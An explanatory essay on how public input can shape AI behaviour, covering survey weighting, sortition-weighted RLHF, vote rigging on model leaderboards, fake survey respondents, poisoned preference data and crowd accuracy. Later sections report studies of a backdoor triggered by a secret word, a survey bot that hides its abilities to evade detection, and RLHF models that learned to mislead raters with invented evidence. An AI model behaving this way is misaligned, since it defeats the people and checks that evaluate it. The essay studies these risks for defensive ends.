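Weighting has turned a minority into a majority, but it has also made the result less stable because a few eccentric walkers now count three times each. Statisticians routinely report a smaller effective sample size to allow for this, but *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that the usual adjustment ignores any remaining selection bias. The calculation is right only if the walkers who answered think like those who didn't. Meng finds that weighting often reduces the error but is unlikely to make volunteers as good as a random sample when the population is large.

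Pollsters can sometimes improve their estimates by correcting for past errors. Chooi corrected the 2024 survey with the bias measured in 2016, and the typical error for Trump's share fell from 13 percentage points to 5. This worked because the bias had hardly changed in eight years. AI consultations have no record of past errors, though organisers could start one by asking a well-run random sample a few of the consultation's questions.

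*Sortition* adds a lottery to the quotas. The organisers first invite many people, often by sending letters to random addresses. Those who accept form a pool, and anyone who declines can't be selected. A computer then looks for panels of the required size that meet every quota. One widely used procedure assigns each of these panels a probability so that the person least likely to be selected has as high a chance as possible, then the next least likely, and so on. The organisers then draw one panel using these probabilities. Two people in the pool with the same traits have the same chance, and nobody can handpick a member.

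### Training a model on a panel chosen by lottery

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) applied this procedure to preference data in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. They took the PRISM raters as their pool and US adults as the target population, with quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas within a 10% tolerance had 145 members.

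They then trained versions of Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta. The "Hard Panel" version used data only from the 145 panel members. The "Soft Panel" version used data from all 1,394 raters, weighted by each person's chance of selection in the lottery, which gives more influence to people whose traits are scarce in the pool. For comparison, a third version used all raters without weights, a fourth used PRISM's own US sample, and a fifth had no preference training.

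The researchers used the public constitution from the Polis experiment to judge the results. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each of the constitution's 75 principles. It ranked the five models' answers to every question five times, giving 4 points for first place and none for last.

| Training data | Raters | Pairs of answers | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
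| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | none | none | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons, the Hard Panel model beat the model trained on all raters 61.8% of the time, and the Soft Panel model beat it 52.0%. The ranking was the same for two smaller Llama models. Sana and colleagues conclude that a demographically representative set of raters moves a model towards the values of a representative public.

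The Soft Panel result supports this modestly, and the Hard Panel result supports it less than it seems to. The paper proves that Soft Panel training has the same objective as Hard Panel training averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw. The two methods therefore aim at the same demographic balance, yet the Hard Panel has a far larger advantage. Most of the difference probably comes from something else, such as which panel happened to be drawn or repeated training on a small set of answers. The researchers checked part of this by training the Hard Panel model for fewer steps, and it still came first. But they did not report the obvious comparison, a model trained on 145 raters drawn without quotas. Both panel methods also gave every rater equal influence before any weighting, however many comparisons each had supplied, and this could account for some of the Soft Panel's small lead.

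Only 56 of the 145 members of a panel built to resemble US adults came from PRISM's US study. The judge was a language model, and the questions were about general principles. The experiment did not measure whether the models gave dangerous advice less often.

### Are demographic quotas a proxy for values?

Quotas for age, sex and education represent people's values only if those traits predict what people value, and often they predict it poorly. In the PRISM conversations, both religious and irreligious people asked whether God exists, and Kirk and colleagues found that individuals rated answers differently even when they had asked the same thing. The 2024 election survey matched its respondents on demographic traits and still missed Trump voters. A panel can therefore match the census on seven traits and contain nobody who distrusts experts. Sana and colleagues acknowledge this, calling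 quotas "imperfect proxies for values".

Defenders of quotas can reply that the traits matter for other reasons. Someone who uses a wheelchair knows things about crossing a road that other people would have to guess, whatever their politics. Quotas are also easy for outsiders to check, and they stop organisers from filling a panel with people like themselves. The PRISM simulations support the case for quotas, since groups made up only of men or only of white people tended to choose models that served others worse.

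This reply justifies quotas as a safeguard against leaving people out, but not the claim that the panel holds the public's values in the right proportions. Organisers who want to make that claim can add quotas for attitudes, for instance by asking volunteers how much they trust driverless cars and comparing the answers with a good national survey. They can also set quotas for exposure to the risk, such as, in the taxi example, how often people walk, cycle or drive. Each extra quota makes a suitable panel harder to find, and even seven traits had limited Sana and colleagues to 145 people from a pool of almost 1,400.

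### When representativeness matters

A claim that most people want a rule needs a sample that resembles the people it describes. A vote on which of several lawful braking thresholds a city should adopt also needs a representative sample, because a different mix of voters can change the result.

Proportional samples are less useful for protecting small groups. If a drug interaction affects one patient in fifty, a panel of 145 that mirrors all patients will include about three who have experienced it. Organisers can recruit 50 such patients to learn what warning they need, then give their answers less weight in any estimate for all patients. When organisers are listing concerns before a vote, they need a wide range of viewpoints but not a proportional sample, since one person can raise a concern that nobody else had thought of.

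Finding faults in a model requires varied and skilled testers. If a Khmer speaker gets a model to reveal protected information, the fault is real however few users speak Khmer, but a panel that mirrored the population of most countries would have no Khmer speakers. A developer that recruits testers by census quotas may therefore find fewer faults, because it leaves fewer places for unusually good attackers and for people who speak rare languages or have rare medical conditions.

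## How open contribution can be manipulated

Quotas and lotteries protect a result only if the participants are real people who answer honestly. A manipulator can misreport a preference, pose as many people, organise a campaign, corrupt the feedback that trains a model, or flood reviewers with worthless reports. No single defence covers all of these, because a check that catches fake accounts does not detect a real person who votes dishonestly.

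### Voting against one's own opinion

In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that almost every voting rule sometimes rewards dishonesty. Their theorem covers rules that pick one winner from people's rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win, voters may rank the options in any order, and no single person always decides the result, then a voter can sometimes get an outcome they prefer by misreporting their ranking.

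The Borda count illustrates this. Suppose five people vote on how a medical chatbot should respond to a question about a dangerous dose of a drug. Three of them rank a full answer first, an answer with a warning second, and a refusal last. The other two rank the answer with a warning first, the full answer second, and the refusal last. A first choice earns 2 points and a second choice earns 1.

| How people vote | Full answer | Warning | Refusal |
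|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody honestly | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| The two warning supporters put the full answer last | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Both sides put their rival last | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The two people who support the warning win by pretending to prefer a refusal to a full answer. If the other three then pretend to prefer a refusal to the warning, the full answer wins again, but the refusal, which everybody likes least, comes within a point of it.

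For votes on AI behaviour, this means that organisers can't solve the problem by finding a cleverer rule for combining rankings. The theorem doesn't say how often the opportunity arises, though. A voter also needs a fair idea of how others will vote, which is hard to come by in a single poll of a thousand strangers and easy when a website shows a running tally. There are exceptions too. With only two options, majority voting gives nobody a reason to lie. The same holds for a car's braking threshold if preferences fit a scale and the middle voter's favourite wins. Somebody who wants a higher threshold is already on the high side of the middle, and exaggerating doesn't move it. (Where an AI system speaks for each participant, people may also gain influence by the way they instruct it.)

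Preference training ranks answers by something close to a Borda count, and many public leaderboards rank language models in a similar way. Visitors to these sites type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) added up to 10,000 dishonest votes to more than 100,000 real votes on 55 models from one such site, LMArena. Models rose by as many as 20 places, and 23 rose by more than ten. Many models needed fewer than 2,000 dishonest votes to gain two or three places. Dishonest votes between two other models also helped, because a model rises when its nearest rivals fall.

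A manipulator doesn't have to vote dishonestly. One model climbed from 33rd to 18th place when the researchers added only contests in Hungarian, which it handled well, and a voter could have picked the better answer in good faith in each of them. Suppliers can also enter copies of a third model that loses to theirs but beats a rival. Combining these two methods moved models by up to 45 places.

Earlier work found similar weaknesses. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates that 381 votes would lift the lowest-ranked model it considers by four places, while the fifth-place model would need 3,127 votes to rise as far. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) used about 1.7 million past votes and reports that hundreds of new votes were enough to improve a model's rank.

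All three studies used recorded votes, so they show that rigging is feasible but don't show that anyone has done it on a live site. Fleisig's main results also assume that the manipulator can tell which models wrote the answers. The number of votes needed for rigging grows roughly in proportion to the number already cast, and LMArena's main list has more than 5 million votes.

### Fake crowds and organised ones

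In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many participants. The computer scientist John Douceur, who introduced the term in a 2002 paper, argued that a system can practically never rule out such attacks without a trusted authority to vouch for identities.

The largest known manipulation of a public consultation happened in 2017, when the US Federal Communications Commission was preparing to repeal its net-neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. The commission received more than 22 million comments, and the New York Attorney General's office later found that nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press. One college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million of them, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

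Another 8.5 million comments came from a repeal campaign funded by the broadband industry. According to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021), internet providers paid more than $4 million, or roughly 50 cents per comment, to firms that were supposed to collect comments from the public. The Attorney General's office found no evidence that the providers directly knew the firms were making comments up.

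A campaign needn't involve fraud. If a disability charity asks its members to vote for chatbot answers that blind people can use, those members are real and mean what they say. But their turnout reflects how well the charity organises rather than how many people in the country agree, and the people running an open call can't separate the two. US agencies are supposed to weigh the arguments in comments rather than count them, which limits what fake comments can achieve, but someone still had to find the roughly 4 million genuine comments.

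People used to fake a crowd by copying text or paying others to write it. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that uses a language model to fill in surveys. The program assigns each fake respondent an age, income, education and party, remembers its earlier answers, and types at a human pace with typing errors. It failed 10 of 6,000 trials of the questions researchers use to catch careless or automated respondents. To hide its abilities, it also declined 97.7% of tasks that few people could do, such as reciting the US Constitution.

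Westwood then calculated how many such answers would have changed which candidate was ahead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, each with about 1,600 respondents. It took between 10 and 52, depending on the poll.

Researchers disagree about how many programs like this already answer surveys. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave the same survey to people on seven platforms and to 211 people they watched in person. Using five detection tests, they flagged 2.4% of the people they watched, 6% of respondents on the platform Prolific and 41% on a service that recruits through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some of those flagged were probably people who looked up answers or pasted text.

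A study Prolific funded found much less. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the study flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood, who had declined to take part, objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and that outsiders couldn't check its detection tool. In a letter the journal rejected, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) accuse him of overstating the threat and treating separate risks as one. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

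Mechanical Turk is far behind the other platforms in both sets of figures, so the choice of platform matters. This is relevant to AI developers because several of the consultations on model behaviour recruited paid participants online.

### Poisoned feedback

Microsoft's chatbot Tay was an early warning about the risks of letting AI learn from the public. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users coordinated to make it post racist and abusive messages. Not all of these messages resulted from learning, since some of the worst simply repeated what users had told Tay to repeat.

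A rater can corrupt a model by submitting false preferences that teach it a behaviour its developer doesn't want. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) simulated this by altering part of an open dataset from Anthropic, in which raters wrote their own requests and ranked the two answers to each. Such an attack aims to make the model drop its safeguards when a request contains a secret trigger word and behave normally otherwise. A developer who tests the model without that word would see nothing wrong.

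Estimates of how much false data is needed to steer a model vary with the goal. According to *GREAT* (2025), earlier work showed that 1% to 5% is enough. In *RLHFPoison* (2023), an attempt to make a model write longer answers had little effect at 1% and needed at least 3%. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) planted a bias towards mentioning a chosen name with 1,000 or 2,000 false comparisons, depending on the dataset. If the 1,394 raters in Sana and colleagues' experiment had contributed equally, about 42 of them would have supplied 3% of the preference data.

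These are laboratory simulations. A company that hires its raters and checks their work should be harder to attack than one that learns from a feedback button anybody can press.

### Floods of reports

Worthless reports do damage even when they don't change any result, because each one takes up a reviewer's time. The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data that has perhaps thirty billion installations, according to its founder Daniel Stenberg in *The pressure*. From April 2019, curl ran a bug bounty that led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out over $100,000. For years, more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, as people used language models to write long, convincing reports of faults that did not exist.

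Few of these senders were trying to sabotage curl. Stenberg blames the prospect of money and thinks AI had misled some of them. Their submissions still affected the small team much as sabotage would have, and curl ended its bounty on 31 January 2026.

At first the flood of reports stopped. But Curl had moved its reporting to another platform at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the drop was due to ending payments. It returned to its old platform, HackerOne, on 1 March, still without payments. To the team's surprise, reports then came in at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% of them were real, as Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). The success rate had more than tripled, so this meant at least six times as many real vulnerabilities. Almost every report still showed signs of AI use, but the tools had improved. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Stenberg names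 this as the main reason for the change. Maintainers of many other projects told him they had seen the same change.

So ending the bounty can't explain why the reports improved, and the improvement didn't reduce the reviewers' workload. By late spring they were receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg worried about his colleagues' health. Curl then refused all vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August, a break Stenberg had announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). In October, Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026) described reports made with AI as typically accurate but much too wordy. On 5 November, an Anthropic scanning service that curl had asked to join sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, rating 44 as low severity and one as medium (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*).

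### The median and its limit

When people give scores, organisers can blunt manipulation by the way they combine them. Suppose 95 raters give an answer 2 out of 10, and 5 manipulators give it 10. The mean is

(95 × 2 + 5 × 10) ÷ 100 = 2.4

while the median, the score in the middle when all are lined up in order, stays at 2. Had the manipulators been able to enter 1,000 instead of 10, the mean would have risen to 51.9 and the median would still be 2.

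This protection has a limit. In the table, the number of manipulators grows while the total number of raters stays at 100. The last column allows honest raters to disagree. If a share *m* of all raters push upwards together, the median falls 0.5 ÷ (1 − *m*) of the way up the honest scores, ranked from lowest to highest.

| Manipulators | Mean | Median | Where the median falls if honest raters differ |
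|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.40 | 2 | 53% of the way up |
| 25 | 4.00 | 2 | 67% |
| 40 | 5.20 | 2 | 83% |
| 49 | 5.92 | 2 | 98% |
| 51 | 6.08 | 10 | Above every honest score |

If honest raters all agree, the median stays at their score until manipulators make up half of the raters, then jumps to the manipulators' score. But honest raters nearly always differ, so the median starts shifting well before that point. With 40 manipulators, it is at or above the score that about five in six honest raters would give. A median therefore works well against a few manipulators but poorly against someone who can create accounts freely, like the student who submitted 7.7 million comments.

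The median also discounts well-informed outliers as much as it discounts manipulators. The five raters who gave a 10 might have been patients scoring how dangerous an answer was, and the only people in the group who had experienced the drug interaction the answer failed to mention.

### What the other defences cost

Checking identities is the most direct answer to a Sybil attack, and there is some evidence that it works. Zhang and colleagues note that the platforms with few suspect answers have enrolment procedures that seem to stop anyone from launching many programs at once. But identity checks attach names to opinions that people may want to keep private, such as their views on how a chatbot should talk about suicide. They also shut out people without documents and will deter employees who want to report faults in their employer's system. An outside body can do the checking and tell the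 organisers only that each participant is a real and different person, but participants then have to trust that body. People also trade verified accounts. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts in which people buy and sell Mechanical Turk worker numbers.

Requiring a deposit, which senders lose if their report proves worthless, makes flooding expensive without requiring senders to identify themselves. Curl considered a similar measure, an entry fee for reporters, but decided against it for the time being. Stenberg cites the work of handling international payments and disputes, and the risk of losing people who find real problems. A deposit large enough to deter a firm in California might be more than a student in Cambodia can afford, and that student may be the only tester to try the model in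 Khmer.

Rate limits and bans work only as well as the identity check behind them. Curl tried banning people who sent AI-written junk, but they could open a new account the next day. According to LWN, a form that asked whether the reporter had used AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Limits on each person also fall hardest on the most productive contributors. A strict cap would have held back the few skilled people who stood out in Gray Swan's 2026 contest. Curl also accepted no reports for a month, which shut out every contributor but didn't restrict attackers.

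Reputation systems give more weight or faster review to people whose earlier contributions proved sound. They suit fault reports, where reviewers eventually learn who was right. Reviewers have no such check on value questions, and rewarding people for agreeing with the majority would only entrench it. In both cases, newcomers are at a disadvantage. The Melbourne lawyer who became the best performer on Gray Swan's Arena, for example, had no record in security when they started.

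Requiring agreement across opposed groups, as Polis does with group-aware consensus, means that a manipulator has to win over, or infiltrate, more than one camp. It makes a rule harder to push through but can make one easier to block. In the invented Polis vote, "Keep answers short" scored 0.77 with two opinion groups. If enough fake accounts voted alike for the software to treat them as a third opinion group, and all of them disagreed, the score would become

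0.77 × 0 = 0

and the statement would be lost, however many real people wanted it.

Fixing a leaderboard's formula involves similar trade-offs. Fleisig and colleagues tried giving more weight to wins by strong models. The largest gain from entering copies fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. They also suggest grouping requests by type and counting each group equally, so that a burst of requests in Hungarian can't dominate. Someone would then have to choose the groups, and a supplier whose model is good at mathematics would want mathematics to be one of them.

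### Manipulation grows with influence

The safest consultation to run is one whose result nobody will act on. As Fleisig and colleagues point out, leaderboards became worth rigging because they began to affect which models people use and where investors put their money. A manipulator with no scruples will make an attempt when

chance of success × value of the result > cost of trying

Zhang and colleagues gave one expert full knowledge of their detection tests, and the expert built a survey-answering program that the tests never caught. The program cost $6.23 per completed survey, while respondents earned $1, so running it for the pay would lose money. Zhang and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that such programs are rare. But someone who wants to change a poll's result might still run one. Fifty-two answers would cost about $324, and in Westwood's calculation that many were enough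 to change the leader in any of the seven polls.

Suppose a city lets an online vote settle the braking threshold for driverless taxis, and one setting would save an operator $10 million. A 1% chance of tipping the vote would make it worth spending $100,000, which would buy about 16,000 fake answers. The expense of getting each fake account onto a panel would reduce that number, but probably not enough to be reassuring. A clean record in earlier consultations offers little reassurance either. For example, hardly anyone stood to gain by cheating when 1,002 Americans helped to write principles for an experimental model in 2023.

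High stakes also make it harder to decide what to disclose. People affected by a decision should know in advance how the organisers will count the votes, but Zhang and colleagues found that knowing the detection tests was particularly important for evading them. The city could publish the voting rule, keep the tests confidential and let an independent auditor see both.

The city could also ask different people for different things. If a resident reports that a taxi braked late at a certain crossing, engineers can check the report against the car's records, whoever sent it. Nobody can check a stated preference that way. The city could therefore accept reports and arguments from anyone, as long as its staff have time to read them, and let residents invited by letter choose the threshold. Westwood thinks samples drawn from postal addresses are probably immune to his program, since respondents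 can't volunteer for them. The operator could still try to lobby or bribe the people chosen, but it would have to find them first, and any of them could report it.

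## What a crowd can judge well and badly

Real residents who answer honestly can still be wrong when a question has a right answer. They can vote on how many needless stops are worth one fewer injury to express what they want, but whether the taxis' software contains a fault is a matter of fact. A crowd's chance of judging that correctly depends on conditions that people have studied since the eighteenth century.

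### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a group taking a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct whatever the group decides. If all voters have the same better-than-even chance of being right, and each is right or wrong independently of the others, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties). Its chance of being right approaches certainty.

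If each of 101 voters is right with probability q, the chance that at least 51 are right is

sum, for k from 51 to 101, of C(101, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(101 − k)

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of 101. This gives:

| Accuracy of each voter | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 84% |
| 52% | 66% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 45% | 16% |

An expert who is right nine times in ten does worse than a majority vote of 101 independent people who are each right six times in ten, but much better than a majority vote of 101 people who barely beat a coin toss. *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* notes that when each person is right less than half the time, the majority's accuracy falls towards zero as the group grows, because a large group almost always picks the answer that its members individually lean towards.

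The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists. There is clearly a correct drug dose, but people dispute whether moral questions have correct answers, so the theorem gives little support for deciding by vote what an AI system should value.

### When voters make the same mistake

People who have never met can make the same mistake because they learned the same misconception or read the same misleading answer. Suppose that on three-quarters of questions the evidence points the right way and each voter is right 70% of the time. On the other quarter it misleads them, and each is right only 30% of the time. Their average accuracy is still

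0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%

but a majority of 101 will get nearly all the straightforward questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong. It is therefore right about 75% of the time, not 98%, and a million voters would do no better. Crowds can even do worse than their members. If each voter is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% on the rest, the average is again 60%, but the majority is right only half the time.

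Statisticians can express the loss as a number of effective votes. If k voters' errors have an average correlation of φ, then

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine language models from seven model families. The models judged how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows from or contradicts the other, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent. Adding more models at that correlation could not raise the total above about 2.6 effective votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges were worth about 3.5 votes, and that differences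 in model family, prompt style or training did not remove the shared errors.

These figures describe AI judges, which developers use alongside or instead of human raters. Human errors may be less correlated, but even with a correlation of 0.1, 101 people would be equivalent to about nine independent voters.

### Insults and medical advice

A crowd is close to ideal for judging whether an AI's answer is insulting. People need no special training to recognise most insults, and whether words are insulting depends largely on how people take them. But if an answer contains a regional slur that none of the 101 raters knows, they will all miss it. The people the slur targets are better judges, even if there are few of them.

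Medical advice is harder for a crowd to judge because a wrong answer can read as well as a right one. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports three online experiments with about 100 people each. The questions came from a website where doctors answer patients, and GPT-3, an early language model, supplied alternative answers. Four physicians sorted the AI answers into high and low accuracy. In one experiment, participants who did not know the source called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, along with 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. They were also about as willing to follow the low-accuracy AI advice as the doctors' advice.

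If every rater had an 87% chance of approving each low-accuracy answer, a majority vote of 101 raters would approve practically all of them. The raters may have judged slightly better than this suggests, because the physicians who set the accuracy labels evidently knew that a machine had written the answers. Six other physicians, who did not know this, saw no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers and the doctors'. GPT-3 is long obsolete, and newer models probably make fewer errors, but that doesn't make the remaining errors easier for a lay reader to spot.

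### Technical work that hides a fault

Suppose a model has written thousands of lines of code for a hospital's drug-dispensing system, and the code contains one dangerous fault. Most people could not read the code, and those who could would often miss the fault. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), reviewers of scientific manuscripts in controlled trials found between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, and training helped little. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker on 60 published AI papers, and people who examined its findings confirmed 263 mistakes, 86 of which they considered substantive.

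Experts who review an AI system's judgements have similar trouble. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that assesses teaching videos, experts caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of correct outputs. If five reviewers had those rates and erred independently, the result would depend heavily on how the organisers combined their verdicts:

| Rule for rejecting the work | Faulty work rejected | Sound work rejected |
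|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer objects | 44% | 10% |
| At least three of five object | 39% | 1% |
| Any of five objects | 94% | 41% |

A majority vote would catch fewer faults than one reviewer working alone. Organisers should therefore treat each objection as a fault report to investigate, but they would still need to find people who can judge the reports.

Pooling objections from AI reviewers also catches more errors, though not all of them. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. In safety work, an omission could be a test that nobody ran. Litvak did not count false alarms, so we can't tell how much checking the pooled list would have required.

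The amount of work to check is also growing. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no known research on how people could keep up when AI systems write the code and run the experiments.

### Models that learn to win approval

Raters who can't check an answer may also teach a model to be persuasive instead of correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of preference training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge a program and could run tests on it. Both groups judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which.

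| Task | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, scoring model built for the task | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general scoring model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, scored by two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The trained models were hardly more accurate, but people approved their outputs more often. With the scoring model built for the reading task, raters' accuracy fell from about 57% to under 42%. At those rates, the majority of 101 independent raters would go from being right more than 90% of the time to about 4%.

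Wen and colleagues found that the reading model had learned to support wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed the raters' own tests despite being wrong. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so laziness doesn't explain the result.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code behind the study, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the reading passages were cut so short during training that 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The scoring models never saw the passages, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. After Chandna and colleagues corrected these faults for the general scoring model and switched to a newer language model, training raised the language model's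 accuracy from 49% to 72%. The original team replied that they had limited the information deliberately as part of a realistic design, though their paper did not mention this.

The criticism is serious, and the 2024 figures are a poor guide to what ordinary preference training does. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with people, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, which they say has already affected systems trained on users' reactions. OpenAI's overly flattering GPT-4o update of 2025 is the best-known example of a model that learned to please. The 2024 results are also still useful evidence about raters. When a model was persuasive and wrong, for whatever reason, experienced readers with three minutes to decide approved most of its wrong answers.

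More recent studies suggest that raters still rely on appearances. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators were swayed by length, fluency and the number of references, and missed factual errors. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers read transcripts to judge whether an AI system had really followed instructions about how to work, and their majority vote recognised none of the 15 compliant responses. This preprint reports a small study with a deliberately difficult task, so it deserves little weight by itself. But it illustrates that no voting rule can help when the text lacks the evidence voters need.

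### What ordinary people know

Experts lack some kinds of knowledge too. A night nurse may know which alarms her colleagues have learned to ignore, and a blind user knows whether a chatbot's description of a street is good enough to rely on while walking. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that any outward sign of competence can mislead, so excluding people without a university education might make a group's judgment worse.

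Earlier examples support this reply. Singapore's testers exposed a weakness far faster in Khmer than in English, and the public's constitution put more weight on access for disabled people than Anthropic's own. Neither exercise compared local people with experts on the same set of answers, so we can't tell from them how often local knowledge makes the difference. They do show that a developer can miss something that outsiders supply.

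In a majority vote, people without that knowledge can outvote those who have it. Suppose 101 people vote on whether an answer in Khmer is dangerous. Three of them read Khmer and are right 95% of the time, while the other 98 guess. The majority will be right about 61% of the time, whereas a majority of the three Khmer readers alone would be right about 99% of the time.

### Routing, briefing and discussion

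The Khmer example suggests sending each question to the people who can answer it. This is simple when a short test can identify them, but few people know every field that a long technical report covers. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes a way to combine the judgements of narrow specialists, who may be able to rule out a wrong answer even when they can't identify the right one. The method uses many of these partial judgements, along with a few complete ones, to estimate how well an AI system performs. Two specialists could still both miss a fault that arises only where their fields meet.

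Experts can also write down their standards for an AI judge to apply. In a preliminary comparison, *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) found that such guidance brought an AI judge closer to expert consensus on how well answers used their sources. The correlation with the experts' overall scores was still only 0.37, so this judge could help sort many answers but shouldn't make the final decision on a dangerous one.

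Briefing instead raises the accuracy of everyone in the group. But it also gives them all the same source, so any mistake in it misleads them all. Organisers can reduce that risk by having experts on opposing sides write separate briefings and letting members question both sides.

Discussion spreads what members know. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it gives each member more sources to draw on but makes members' sources more alike, and a group whose members already think alike gains little from it. In a mathematical model, *The wisdom of stalemates* found that groups whose members exchanged opinions until they reached consensus were substantially more accurate than groups that simply voted. The advantage was particularly large when everyone had some of the information in common. In real discussions, some people are loud and others defer to them, which is a good reason to collect each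 person's answer privately before anyone speaks.

A weekend of briefing and discussion could give residents a good understanding of the trade-off in setting the braking threshold, but it would not teach them to find a fault in the braking software.

### AI representatives

Few people can spend a weekend on every decision about AI. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, published in November 2026, Anthis, Burke and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago tested AI agents that discuss policy on people's behalf. The researchers recruited US participants with quotas for age, gender, race or ethnicity, and political affiliation, and had 746 after excluding those who failed an attention check.

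Each person divided a budget among four priorities on AI safety topics. For privacy, for example, the options included limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data. Everybody tried three processes in random order, each on a different topic:

- In *direct discussion*, the participant debated with four AI agents playing other people, while another agent drafted the policy.
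- With *pluralistic agents*, an AI agent interviewed the participant and then took their place in the debate.
- With a *single AI*, one model interviewed the participant and wrote the policy alone, using four mock interviews to represent other people.

Most participants preferred to take part themselves. On a scale from 1 to 10, average satisfaction was 7.6 for direct discussion, 6.9 for agents and 6.1 for the single AI. Anthis and colleagues report that agents recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% matches the results of a questionnaire that participants completed after each process, in which agents scored 0.26 standard deviations above the single AI and direct discussion scored 0.38 above it:

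0.26 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 68%

The same calculation gives about 58% for the direct comparison of all three processes and 40% for ratings people gave during the discussions. Agents came second on every satisfaction measure, but how close they came depends on the question.

In the study by Anthis and colleagues, "direct discussion" also involved no other humans. Participants were evenly split when asked to compare agents with a discussion among people. They generally thought their agent had represented them accurately, though one felt that the agent had been "steamrolled". People who send a representative miss some of the arguments that might have changed their minds, and participants changed their own budgets less after using agents (by an average of 13.9 percentage points) than after direct discussion (15.4).

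Agents may not give everyone equal influence. In 5,947 simulated debates, the researchers gave invented people's agents different instructions and measured how close the final budget came to what each person wanted:

similarity = 100 − half the sum of the differences between the two budgets

Someone who wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 but got 25 for each priority would score 100 − (15 + 5 + 5 + 15) ÷ 2 = 80. People scored higher if they told their agent to be wordier or less cooperative, or to state their preferences in numbers. Agents had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 rather than one of four other models. Whether an agent's style was logical or emotional made no significant difference. Anthis and colleagues warn that manipulators could exploit such effects, and 80% of the human participants were at least moderately worried about this.

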